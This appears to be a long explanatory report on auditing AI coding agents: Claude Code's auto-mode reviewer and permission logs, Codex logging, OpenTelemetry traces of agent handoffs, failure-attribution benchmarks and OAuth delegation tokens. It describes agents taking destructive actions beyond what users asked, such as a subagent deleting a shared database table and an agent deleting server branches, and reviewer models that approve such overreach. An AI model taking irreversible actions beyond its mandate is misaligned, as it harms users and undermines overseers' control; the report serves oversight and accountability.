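*Auto mode for Claude Code*, by the programmer Willison (2026), covered the launch of auto mode on 24 March 2026. Until that August, Claude Code asked the user for approval by default. Since 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has set another default. Companies on the enterprise plan still had to opt in then, though Anthropic planned to change that too.

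Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which tool calls run automatically and which are reviewed first. Calls to tools that can only read or search run automatically, as do edits inside the project folder and calls that match a user's rules. Most other calls, including those that run shell commands, make web requests or start subagents, go to a separate AI model. This model first makes a quick check that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the calls it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, which makes it less likely to approve something because of the agent's arguments or hostile text on a web page.

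One of Anthropic's examples of an action to block closely resembles Ana's case. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code repository), and the agent tried to delete the shared copies on the server. The deletion was irreversible, and the request was vague enough that the user may have meant only the local copies.

Even so, auto mode might not have saved Ana's table, because the user's rules apply before the reviewer runs. Auto mode sets aside rules that would let an agent run any code at all, but a rule limited to database commands might stay in force and let the command through without review. The handoff is also a problem, because within a subagent the coordinating agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. The reviewer would have received a request to remove data nobody used any more. Anthropic knows that such tasks "look fully authorized",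 so it also runs the reviewer when one agent delegates work to another.

For the first six months or so of auto mode, Claude Code's log didn't separate the reviewer's decisions from those made by ordinary rules. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic added the reviewer's verdict and the permission mode to each decision entry, so that companies could tell the two apart. The verdict field is called "classifier_verdict". Anthropic's Cowork documentation lists four values:

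- "allow", when the reviewer approves the call
- "block", when it blocks the call, or sometimes when the check fails partway through
- "no_verdict", when the check runs but gives no usable answer
- "unavailable", when the check can't run or can't finish

Cowork refuses the call in the last two cases. Without separate values, an investigator could mistake a network fault for a judgement that the action was dangerous. The value "block" still partly mixes the two.

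The "permission_mode" field records the current mode with every approval decision. An investigator can therefore read the mode from any decision without searching for the last change, even if the mode never changed during the session.

With both fields, the log gives better evidence of the automated reviewer's decisions than of Ben's rule. The entry for call 4 shows that the reviewer allowed it. Call 3 is only a little clearer than it was without the fields. Its entry has no verdict, so the reviewer probably played no part, and the default mode rules out a bypass, but any of several rules and grants could still have allowed the read. The same is true of Ana's deletion.

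Even when the log clearly records an "allow", it doesn't record the reason. When the reviewer blocks a call, a third new field can name the built-in rule that the call broke, but there is no equivalent for approvals. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that something the user had said amounted to permission. If the log showed which words the reviewer had relied on, an investigator could check whether the user had agreed to the action.

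Anthropic is still changing what it logs. On 21 October it added an entry for every call that a rule, the reviewer, a hook or another safeguard had stopped or questioned, and six days later it stopped sending it. Anthropic gave no reason in its list of changes. A company that had built an audit procedure around the entry would have had to rebuild the procedure within a week.

### Other limits of the log

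The command in the decision entry may not be the command that ran, because a hook can approve a call and rewrite it at the same time. For example, if an agent tries to delete a folder, a hook might change the command so that it only lists the folder's contents. The decision entry and the result entry can then contain different commands, and an investigator who read only the decision entry would think that the folder was gone. The identifier on the tool call lets the investigator match the two entries and compare them.

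Claude Code logs from before version 2.1.216 can contain refusals that nobody made. If Claude Code failed to get a usable answer to a permission request, for example because the connection closed while the request was pending, it logged "user_reject". Later versions log "config", which doesn't attribute the failure to a person but wrongly suggests that a setting caused it. In SDK sessions, the older versions also logged "user_reject" when somebody interrupted the agent while a request was pending. Anyone counting how often staff refused an agent's requests therefore needs to know which version wrote each entry. Regulation 157 makes the driving software's version part of the evidence for much the same reason.

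The log may also fail to identify the person. In an ordinary session, entries include the account's email address, if Claude Code has it, and a random identifier for the installation, which changes if someone deletes the file that holds it. But when several people use Claude in a shared Slack channel, it works under an identity shared by the whole organisation. Anthropic warns companies not to rely on the user fields to identify who made a request there. If Ana's request had come through such a channel, investigators would have had to look for her name in Slack's records.

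The log export is off by default, and a company that turns it on must separately turn on the text of requests and the details of tool calls. With only the export on, the entries for Ana's case would give the length of her request but not its text. They would show that an agent had run a shell command, but not that the command deleted a table. There are good reasons for this default, since requests and commands often contain customer data or passwords. Claude Code also keeps a transcript on the user's computer, which could fill some of the gaps, but Anthropic describes its format as internal and liable to change with any release.

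A project's shared settings can turn off the export, which keeps the events from leaving the machine, unless an administrator or certain settings outside the project have fixed that choice. Ben could have turned it off in the same file where he wrote his rule. Anthropic does prevent shared settings from turning the export on or choosing where the data go.

### How Codex records the same decisions

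On 19 March 2026 an OpenAI engineer changed the source field in Codex's version of the decision entry. OpenAI's *codex-otel* (2026), the part of the Codex source code that handles logging, now records an approval by a person as "user", one from settings as "config", and one by the automated reviewer as "automated_reviewer". Codex would therefore have logged call 4 with a different source from a call allowed by a rule. Claude Code's log could not separate the two until about seven months later.

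OpenAI was slower to update its manual. As of May, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* still described the field as showing only whether a decision came from "config vs user". A security team that relied on the manual might write a search that counts every approval not marked "config" as a person's, including those made by a model.

Codex's reviewer checks only some of the agent's actions. A user or company has to turn it on, and it then handles requests to go beyond the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex may write files and run commands. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, actions within the sandbox or the allowed policy continue without review. Codex still needs the user's permission to control an ordinary app on the computer.

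The reviewer can also approve a high-risk action if it finds that the user has sufficiently authorised it, according to OpenAI's (2026) account of how it runs Codex internally. As in Claude Code, the entry shows that the reviewer approved the action, but the approval may rest on something a person wrote twenty minutes earlier.

Codex handles some of the surrounding information better. Its log entries include the software version and the approval settings in force, and a project's shared settings can't change how it exports the log. Its rules for commands can also include a written justification. One of OpenAI's example rules allows two commands for viewing proposed code changes, with the justification that they are read-only. If Ben had been required to write a justification, he might have put "saves time while I set up test tables". A colleague reading that three months later would have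 had a reason to delete the rule, and an investigator would have known that Ben never meant it to cover the finance department's data.

Like Claude Code, Codex doesn't export its log or include the text of requests in it unless someone turns on those settings. OpenAI has turned on both for its own staff. When its security software raises an alert about something Codex did on an employee's computer, an AI agent reviews the original request, tool calls, approval decisions, results and any blocked network connections in the Codex log. It then passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the activity was normal behaviour, an innocent mistake or something more serious.

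OpenAI argues that ordinary security logs show what happened, such as a program starting or a file changing, but leave investigators to work out why. That fits Ana's case well, but the account gives no figures for how often the analysis is right or how much time it saves. This kind of triage depends heavily on the quality of the source field. If Codex sent a file to an unfamiliar website, approval by the employee would suggest that the employee meant to send it, while approval by the automated reviewer would leave open whether the employee knew.

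### What a recorded "yes" proves

An entry of "user_temporary" in the interactive version is good evidence that someone at the keyboard approved the command. It doesn't show whether they read it, and Anthropic's figures suggest that people often don't. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August 2026 it reported 97 percent. Anthropic doesn't describe the sample or period for either figure, so the difference may not be a trend.

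An approval rate of 97 percent doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If 97 percent of the commands were harmless, a careful user would approve that many. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, which shows that they do object to some things. But people can reject a plan for many reasons, such as wanting a different design, while they usually have little reason to refuse a harmless command.

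An experiment provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of them (89 percent). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and the reverse happened in 6 cases.

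The testers were paid to finish a task in an environment set up for the study, where destroying a file would not have hurt them. A programmer with access to a company's real customer data might well be more careful. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its product. Still, it's hard to attribute such a low refusal rate entirely to these factors. The rate also fell during a session, from about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

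An investigator can take that decline into account by counting the earlier log entries in a session that came from a person, which shows whether a "yes" was the third in the session or the eightieth. The time a person took to answer would help too. Claude Code can record how long each call waited for a decision, but only through its tracing feature, which is still in testing and off by default. An answer within half a second to a forty-word command would be a strong sign that nobody had read it. A ten-minute wait would be harder to interpret, since the person could have been studying the command or away from the computer.

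Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. People chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work, so the difference doesn't prove that auto mode is safer. Still, a harmful action in a session with manual approval isn't necessarily one that the user asked for.

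Users have often also turned off approval prompts for some or all commands. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and 62 percent had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Many of the rules cover a program such as Python, which can run almost any code. Ben's rule was fairly ordinary by these standards. In the interactive version, the log records every call that such a rule allows as "config".

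### Supervising by interrupting

However, approving each step may be a poor way to supervise an agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, experienced users turned on full automatic approval more often than newcomers but also interrupted the agent more often, which supports this view.

Anthropic says its data on automatic approval cover all interactive Claude Code use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The report came out the following February, so anyone in that group with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. The most experienced users in the data were therefore very heavy users, and their habits may not be typical of someone like Ana. Some people who had bad experiences also presumably quit long before their 750th session. Anthropic adds that part of the rise in automatic approval may just reflect people changing a default they never liked.

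Some of the extra interruptions may have replaced refusals, in which case they don't show that experienced users supervise more closely. A user who approves every step can redirect the agent by answering "No", so there is little need to interrupt. Once the agent stops asking for approval, interrupting is the main way left to object. Experienced users also still left about nine in ten turns uninterrupted, and it's unclear what happened in those. In some, the user was probably watching and saw nothing wrong, while in others nobody was watching.

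A user may also not have time to interrupt. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, according to a summary of the report on jc-aiwiki, a site of notes on AI research. By early January, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Few people would watch a screen for that long without a break, and even an attentive user couldn't have stopped the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. An approval step holds a dangerous command until somebody answers, whereas a user who relies on interrupting has to notice the command before it finishes.

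Supervising an agent by interrupting it leaves much weaker evidence than answering approval questions. The decision entry can record that a person said yes or no, but not that a person watched the agent work and saw no reason to stop it, so the log can't distinguish that person from someone who was away. This doesn't make interrupting a worse way to supervise. A user who isn't constantly questioned may have more attention for the moments that matter, and the experiment with the paid testers shows how little the questions can achieve.

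Claude Code keeps a running total of active time, with a separate count for the user's keyboard activity. If that count had risen around 15:42, it would suggest that Ana was at her computer when the subagent deleted the table, but it wouldn't show whether she was reading the subagent's output or typing a request about something else.

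## Tracing handoffs between agents

Claude Code's log covers one product. When agents in separate programs share a job, an investigator first has to work out which log entries belong to that job. Tracing makes this easy by giving those entries a common identifier. A trace shows which agent called which, but usually not whether the calling agent could still make decisions after the call.

### How a trace fits together

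The first program to work on a job creates a random identifier for the whole trace and another for its own span, the record of one timed operation such as an agent's run. Each later span has its own identifier and also stores the identifiers of the trace and of its parent, the span that started it. Monitoring software uses these links to draw the spans as a tree, even if they arrive out of order from different machines.

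A program that hands off work has to send the identifiers with it. When one program calls another over the web, it puts the trace's identifier and its own span's identifier in a header, a line of technical information sent with the request. The second program reads the header and records the caller's span as the parent of its own. The web standard Trace Context defines the header's format, so programs from different makers can read it.

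If a program drops the header, the next program starts a new trace. *The Distributed Trace That Goes Dark at the Agent Handoff* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes an investigator who knows roughly when the first agent passed on the job, finds forty traces from the specialist agent for that period, and has to compare timestamps and record numbers by hand to identify the right one. The specialist's instructions may also be missing, because everyone assumed the trace had captured them. Agents can also pass on work by writing a file or posting in a chat channel, which have no obvious place for a header.

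### OpenTelemetry's names for what agents do

Claude Code's log uses a format from the OpenTelemetry project, which also publishes conventions for generative AI. These conventions are agreed names for spans and for the fields attached to them, called attributes. The table combines OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* with its list of attributes, *Gen AI*.

| Span | What it covers | Main attributes | Recorded only if someone turns it on |
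|---|---|---|---|
| invoke_workflow | A process that coordinates several agents or other operations | Name of the workflow | Messages in and out |
| invoke_agent | One run of an agent | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; model | Standing instructions, messages, definitions of the available tools |
| execute_tool | One tool call | Tool's name and type; identifier of the call | Arguments and result |

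The version attribute resembles the identifiers that EU investment firms assign to their algorithms, and it has the same weakness, because a team can change an agent without changing its version number. The attribute also appears only if the application supplies it.

In this invented trace, Ana's coordinating agent calls the database subagent and waits for its report. It then hands the rest of the job to a third agent, which deals with stored files. The "chat" span records a call to the coordinator's language model.

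```
invoke_workflow customer_cleanup      15:40:02 – 15:47:30
└─ invoke_agent coordinator           15:40:03 – 15:47:29
   ├─ invoke_agent database_agent     15:41:10 – 15:42:20
   │  └─ execute_tool run_sql         15:42:00 – 15:42:01
   ├─ chat                            15:42:21 – 15:42:30
   └─ invoke_agent file_agent         15:42:31 – 15:47:28
      └─ execute_tool delete_files    15:46:12 – 15:46:15
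```

### Who called whom, and who could still decide

The coordinator is the parent of both other agents, and the two links look the same. But the database agent controlled its part only until it reported back. At 15:42:21 the coordinator was making decisions again and could have noticed that a table was gone and warned Ana. From 15:42:31 the file agent made all the decisions, and the coordinator only passed on its final answer.

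The trace doesn't show whether the coordinator handed control to the file agent. The coordinator made no more model calls after 15:42:31, which could mean that it had handed over control, or that it was waiting to check the file agent's work and the program stopped before it could. It may also have had the power to cancel the file agent and never used it. A parent-child link records that one operation started another, but control also depends on what the coordinator could have done.

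A framework, the software on which developers build their agents, might instead end the coordinator's span at the handoff and place the file agent directly under the workflow. That tree would represent the handoff better, but an investigator could rely on it only if they knew how the framework arranges its trees.

OpenTelemetry compares two frameworks whose traces represent the coordination of agents differently. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a "workflow agent" directs other agents and appears in the trace as an ordinary invoke_agent span. CrewAI treats a "crew" of agents as separate from its members, so the crew gets an invoke_workflow span. The same team could therefore appear to have an agent in charge in an ADK trace but not in a CrewAI trace. A workflow agent may also just run the others in a fixed order, in which case the programmer chose the order, even though the trace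 seems to attribute that choice to an agent.

The conventions have no handoff span. Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents* explains how to send agents' traces to the company's monitoring product. A separate Honeycomb guide advises giving each agent its own name so that handoffs are visible on screen. A new name shows that a different agent is now acting, but not that the previous one has given up control. PlexusOne's *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions for Agentic AI*, a small open-source extension, lists handoffs among what the conventions lack and adds attributes for them. Knowing whether the coordinator was due to get the result back for a decision, and whether it could cancel the work, would settle most of the doubt about Ana's trace.

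It can also be hard to tell whether a person started an agent. Krishnachaitanyakc points out in *Add gen_ai.agent.invocation.trigger attribute to invoke_agent spans* that these spans look identical whoever triggered them, so someone has to follow the tree upwards by hand. Even reaching the top doesn't prove that a person started the job, because a timer could have. The proposed attribute would record the trigger, but it isn't in OpenTelemetry's list. Message roles, such as "user" and "assistant", can mislead too. A coordinator's instruction may be labelled "user" when it reaches the subagent, so an investigator who opened only the subagent's span might think that Ana had written it.

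### No standard field for an approval

OpenTelemetry's list has no attribute for an approval, the person who gave it, or delegation. A company can record that the database agent ran a command, but it has no standard way to link a person's approval to that call. Some products add their own entries, such as Claude Code's "tool_decision", so a team that uses several products has to learn to read each one's entries.

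An essay by the AI company TinyFish offers a convincing explanation, which is that the conventions serve developers and not auditors. They identify the version of the agent that ran, but not who authorised it or within what limits. (Proving that authority takes more than a field in a trace.)

The conventions are still unfinished. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, found no official release there by 21 August, though contributors had added a "plan" operation. On 4 December, Holloran wrote in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (2026) that everything in the repository was still marked "Development", so names can still change. The list without an approval field predates some of this work, so a team should check the repository for one before creating its own.

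One proposal comes close to what Ana's investigators would need. It comes from Kube Agentic Networking, a community project for Kubernetes, which is a system for running software on many machines. The project proposes recording access decisions as spans. When an agent asks to use a tool through a gateway, the trace would show the check and the rule that applied. If no rule allows the call, the gateway refuses it and records a rule named "default-deny", so that the refusal doesn't look like a missing entry. A span like this for Ana's deletion could have named Ben's rule, which Claude Code's entry recorded only as "config". Investigators would still have needed the settings file's history to find out that Ben wrote the rule.

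Even the existing names are unreliable, because tools use them inconsistently. Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, compared more than a dozen tools in May for *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*. Two, Langfuse and OpenInference, replaced the standard names with their own. OpenLIT otherwise followed the conventions closely, but it attached tool calls to the parent span instead of giving each its own. Someone searching its traces for execute_tool spans would find none and might conclude that the agent had never used a tool. Groves warns that mismatched names make a dashboard show zeros with no error message, and that one layer that ignores the conventions can break the whole chain.

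Traces also vary with the version of the conventions in use. The invoke_workflow span first appeared in version 1.41, according to Greptime (2026), a database company. OpenTelemetry also tells makers of older tracing software to keep producing the old names by default until users opt in to the new ones. Two programs in the same company can therefore describe the same kind of action differently.

### What the trace leaves out

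Busy systems produce more spans than most companies want to store, so many companies keep only a sample of their traces. Some choose at random when a trace begins. The header then carries that choice to the other programs, so the company keeps whole traces. OpenTelemetry recommends recording a few attributes, including the operation and the model, as soon as a span starts, because they can help with this choice. None of these attributes would have marked Ana's job as worth keeping. If her company kept one trace in a hundred at random, hers would have a 99 percent chance of being discarded.

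Other companies wait until each trace is complete and keep the ones with errors or long delays. That method would probably have missed the deletion too, because the command finished in a second without an error.

Sampling works well for debugging because a fault that slows down thousands of requests will show up even in a small sample of them. An audit concerns one particular action, and sampling may have discarded its trace. Sampling also makes a missing trace hard to interpret, since the agent may never have run, the export may have failed or the sampler may have discarded the trace. Honeycomb advises against sampling the traces of AI agents. It has a commercial interest in that advice because it sells a product that stores traces, but the advice is sound for audits.

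A trace can also fail to record that a person stopped an agent. Programs normally send a span when it ends. If Ana had killed the coordinator's process, its unfinished span might never have left her computer. The trace would then contain tool calls with a missing parent and no sign that anyone had intervened, even though her intervention would have been the most important control transition of the afternoon.

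The other large gap is that, by default, the conventions leave out prompts, replies and the arguments of tool calls, much as Claude Code's log does. Holloran defends this partly for privacy and partly because prompts are often too large for the systems that store traces. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* says the results of tool calls are also recorded only on request.

In Ana's case, the most serious loss would be the coordinator's paraphrase of her request, which might not exist anywhere else. Investigators need that paraphrase to tell whether the coordinator garbled the request or the subagent misread a reasonable instruction.

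Honeycomb suggests protecting such content by removing sensitive parts in the application, removing them on the way to storage, or capturing content only outside production (the systems that real customers use). Capturing content only outside production protects privacy best, but it helps an investigator least because incidents with real consequences happen in production. Holloran notes that the conventions suggest uploading the content separately in production. A company could then restrict access to the content more tightly than to the trace, and delete it sooner.

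### Finding the responsible agent automatically

A complete record can run to a hundred steps or more, and someone still has to find the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on questions that often required searching the web. A program assembled 126 of the systems, each for a particular question, and the other was Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. The models received the full conversation between the agents, which a trace without content would not contain.

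The benchmark assigns responsibility for a failed run to a decisive error. The pair (*i*, *t*) is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded had agent *i*'s action at step *t* been replaced with a correct one, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones allowed to adjust. When a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the answer.

Ana's case shows that this definition is not entirely neutral. If the subagent had asked the finance department about the table, the table would have survived, so the subagent made a decisive error. But the coordinator could also have saved the table by telling the subagent to ask before deleting anything. If that vague instruction counts as a mistake, the coordinator becomes the responsible agent because it acted first. Choosing the earliest error is a convention, like the criteria investment firms set for field 59. It helps people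 decide what to fix, but it doesn't identify who held control when the subagent chose the table.

People also found the task hard. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the annotations, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first answers. They discussed their disagreements until they agreed, so the answers the benchmark treats as correct are partly negotiated.

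Zhang and colleagues tried three methods with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. These are averages over both kinds of system, with and without access to the right answer to the question:

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
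| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best accuracy for naming the agent, 53.5 percent, and for naming the step, 14.2 percent, came from different methods. Reading the whole log at once helped the model judge which agent had gone wrong, but it then named the correct step less often than chance. A combined method, in which the model first named an agent and then searched only that agent's steps, found the correct step in 12.3 percent of the Magentic-One failures, compared with 7.9 percent for the step-by-step method alone. The combined method processed almost nine times as much text as a single reading of the log.

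Accuracy fell as the logs got longer. In logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero at finding the exact step. Counting answers within five steps of the right one as correct raised the best score on the Magentic-One logs to 43 percent. An answer that close would give a programmer a good place to start reading, but a stretch of eleven steps can include several agents and approvals, so it wouldn't show who made the decision.

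The methods did better when their verdicts were taken together across many failures. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the Magentic-One agent that most often made the decisive error. Such a result wouldn't help someone investigating a single deleted table, but a company with hundreds of failures could use it to choose which agent to improve, even if many of the individual verdicts were wrong.

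The study's reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, did not consistently outperform GPT-4o. All of these models are now far behind the best, so the figures reflect how hard the task was in early 2025 and probably understate what a current model could do.

Later work has focused on why the simple methods fail. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that they often confuse symptoms with causes. It instead uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among its contributors. This allows for shared responsibility, which naming a single "responsible agent" does not. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the benchmark's definition but models how one agent's error spreads to the others, because the step where a failure becomes visible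 may only be a consequence of an earlier step.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can name the correct agent but the wrong step, since one agent may act many times. Agent accuracy is therefore the weaker test, and a tool with only that figure reported may have found the right agent for the wrong reason. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a newer benchmark, reports both agent and step accuracy, averaged over three runs so that a lucky run is less likely to distort the result. Scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same logs, the same permitted distance from the right step and the same access to the correct answer.

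None of these tasks has a human participant whom the model could name. In Who&When, every team member is a language model, and people only wrote the questions and annotated the failures. The 2026 papers likewise look for the responsible agent among AI agents. The formal setting in Who&When also assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step, so it doesn't cover agents working in parallel or a person and a machine sharing control, as McGee and Autopilot did.

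A model given this task for Ana's deletion would have to choose between the coordinator and the subagent. It could not answer "Ben", because his rule was never a step in the conversation. If the log recorded each approval as a separate step, with the name of whoever wrote the rule, Ben would at least be a candidate.

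## Access tokens that name both the user and the agent

Even if Ana's company had logged Ben's rule, the database would still have recorded the deletion under her name, because the subagent used her login. Many services let a program present an access token instead of a login, and a token can identify both the agent and the person it is working for.

An access token is a piece of text that a program sends with each request to show what it may do. To connect an agent to the customer database, Ana would log in at her company's authorization server, which would issue the agent a token. The agent wouldn't see her password, and the company could limit which actions the token allows and how long it lasts. This arrangement follows OAuth, a standard also used by apps that read a person's calendar.

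Any program that holds an ordinary token can use it. If the token identifies only Ana, the database can't distinguish her commands from an agent's, so it logs both as "ana". Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a guide to the company's login software, warns that in such logs "it can appear that user X did Y" when an agent did it.

### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways of acting for someone else. In impersonation, the agent's token identifies only the user, so the receiving service can't tell the agent from the user. In delegation, the token identifies both.

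Impersonation can still be tightly limited, for example to a short lifetime or a single use. A security team could therefore cut an agent's permissions to the minimum, and the log would still show only Ana.

In a token exchange, the coordinating agent sends Ana's token to the authorization server as the "subject_token" to get a new token. It can also send an "actor_token" that identifies itself. Without an "actor_token", the server can only issue a token for impersonation. Even if the agent includes one, the standard lets the server choose whether to issue a token that identifies both Ana and the agent. Whether Ana's agents appear in a log can therefore depend on an optional part of the request and on how the server was configured.

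### Reading a delegated token

The coordinator's token might contain these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://customer-db.example.com",
  "exp": 1796140800,
  "scope": "customers.read customers.delete",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| iss | The authorization server that issued the token |
| aud | The service that should accept it |
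| exp | When it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 16:00 UTC on 1 December 2026) |
| scope | What it permits, here reading and deleting customer records |
| sub | The subject, whose authority the agent is using |
| act | The actor, which is using that authority |

When the coordinator passes on the database work, the subagent can exchange this token for its own. The new token's last two fields would be:

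```
"sub": "ana",
"act": {
  "sub": "database_agent",
  "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
}
```

Ana is still the subject. The outermost "act" identifies the current actor, and each nested "act" identifies the actor before it.

Under RFC 8693, the database must base its access decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the subagent can't gain access just because a more trusted agent came before it in the chain. But the database also can't refuse the deletion on the grounds that the request came through the coordinator.

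The exchange could also have reduced the subagent's permissions. If the new token's scope had contained only "customers.read", the subagent could have looked for old tables but not deleted any.

An optional field called "may_act" identifies a party that is allowed to become the actor. Ana's original token could use it to authorise the coordinator in advance. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposal for using these fields consistently, would not copy "may_act" into later tokens. Those tokens would show that the coordinator had acted, but an investigator would have to get the record of the earlier permission from the authorization server.

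### Getting both names into the log

In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online identity, South (2025) argues that companies should replace impersonation with delegation, in which the access token names both the user and the agent. A gateway in front of a service could read both identities from the token and log who authorised the action and which agent performed it. For Ana's table, the gateway's log would distinguish her from the subagent even if the database's log didn't.

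Many older services can't read a token that names both the user and the agent. South suggests letting the gateway exchange it for a simple key that the older service accepts. The service would then receive only the key, and its log wouldn't include the two names, so investigators would need to keep the gateway's log.

The method also requires an identifier for the agent that distinguishes it from other agents. Companies often rely on the "client_id", which identifies the application registered with the authorization server, but McGuinness points out that one registration can cover several agents. If the coordinator and the database agent ran inside the same registered application, they would have the same "client_id".

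South's argument doesn't extend to agents that operate a web browser as a person would. Such an agent typically uses the session the person has already opened instead of presenting a delegated token, so its clicks reach the website from that person's account.

### What GitHub and Microsoft record

GitHub, which hosts code, already marks actions by agents in the audit log it provides to large customers. Suppose Ben asks its Copilot agent to fix the invoicing program, and Copilot opens a pull request, a proposed change for colleagues to review. These are the fields that GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists as most useful, with the values for Ben's request:

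| Field | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| action | What the agent did | pull_request.create |
| actor_is_agent | Whether the actor was an AI agent | true |
| agent_session_id | The session that produced the event, if there was one | An identifier |
| user | The person who initiated the event | ben |

None of these four fields identifies an approver or an agent that passed the work to Copilot. The log view goes back 180 days, so a company that wants a longer history has to export the log. According to the security firm Cantina, the log also leaves out prompts that a user sends to Copilot on their own computer.

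Each saved code change carries a similar record, listing Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Someone who took "co-author" literally would think Ben had written part of the code. Each change now also links to the session's log, which shows what Copilot did and why.

Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing company accounts, has separate "initiatedBy" and "performedBy" fields in its audit log. Each field can include an "agentType", with values such as "notAgentic" for an ordinary person or program, "agenticAppInstance" for a particular agent and "agentIDuser" for a user account that belongs to an agent. A "blueprintId" identifies the template an agent was made from, so investigators can find other agents made from it.

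Actions by an agent's user account appear among user events, so a search by event category would mix them with actions by people. A program that reads the log through Microsoft's interface also has to send a special header to receive the value "agentIDuser". When an agent runs autonomously rather than for a particular person, the subject of its token is its Microsoft agent identity, so an investigator would need another record to find out which person was responsible.

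### How many companies can trace their agents

In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, 28 percent of organisations said they could reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system across all environments". The survey ran online in September and October 2025 and drew 285 responses from IT and security professionals. Strata Identity, which sells identity management software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

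Strata Identity, the survey's sponsor, says in *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) that the 28 percent can trace actions "back to a human sponsor". That is a stricter test, because a company that traces a deletion to a system, such as a shared service account, may not know which person to ask. The share that can always find a person may therefore be below 28 percent.

The Alliance ran a later survey for Aembit, another identity company. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68 percent couldn't clearly tell agent activity from human activity. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports that 68 percent couldn't do so "very clearly", which might include some who could do it fairly well. The survey's more concrete questions are easier to interpret. In 31 percent of organisations, agents sometimes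 used a person's identity, as Ana's subagent did, and 43 percent relied on shared or generic service accounts.

Both sponsors sell products for this problem, and the respondents were judging their own companies, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate. Borrowed logins and shared accounts are still clearly common.

### Authority and intent

A valid token is evidence that the authorization server granted some authority. It doesn't show that Ana wanted this table deleted. Her token could include "customers.delete" because her job involves deleting customer records, but it wouldn't define which records count as "old".

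In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish holding a valid token from having authority for a specific request. They argue that people should be able to trace each consequential action to a human, keep it within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably provide all three from start to finish.

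One remedy is to keep signed evidence of what the person asked for. South describes a payment protocol from Google in which a user's instruction becomes a signed "Intent Mandate" and approval of a specific purchase becomes a signed "Cart Mandate". A database could likewise keep a signed copy of Ana's request in her own words, including the vague part. If she also signed an approval to delete this particular table, that would be much stronger evidence that she had agreed to it. But for tasks the user has authorised in advance, Google's protocol lets the agent produce the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate. If the database allowed the same, investigators would still have to work out what Ana meant by "old".

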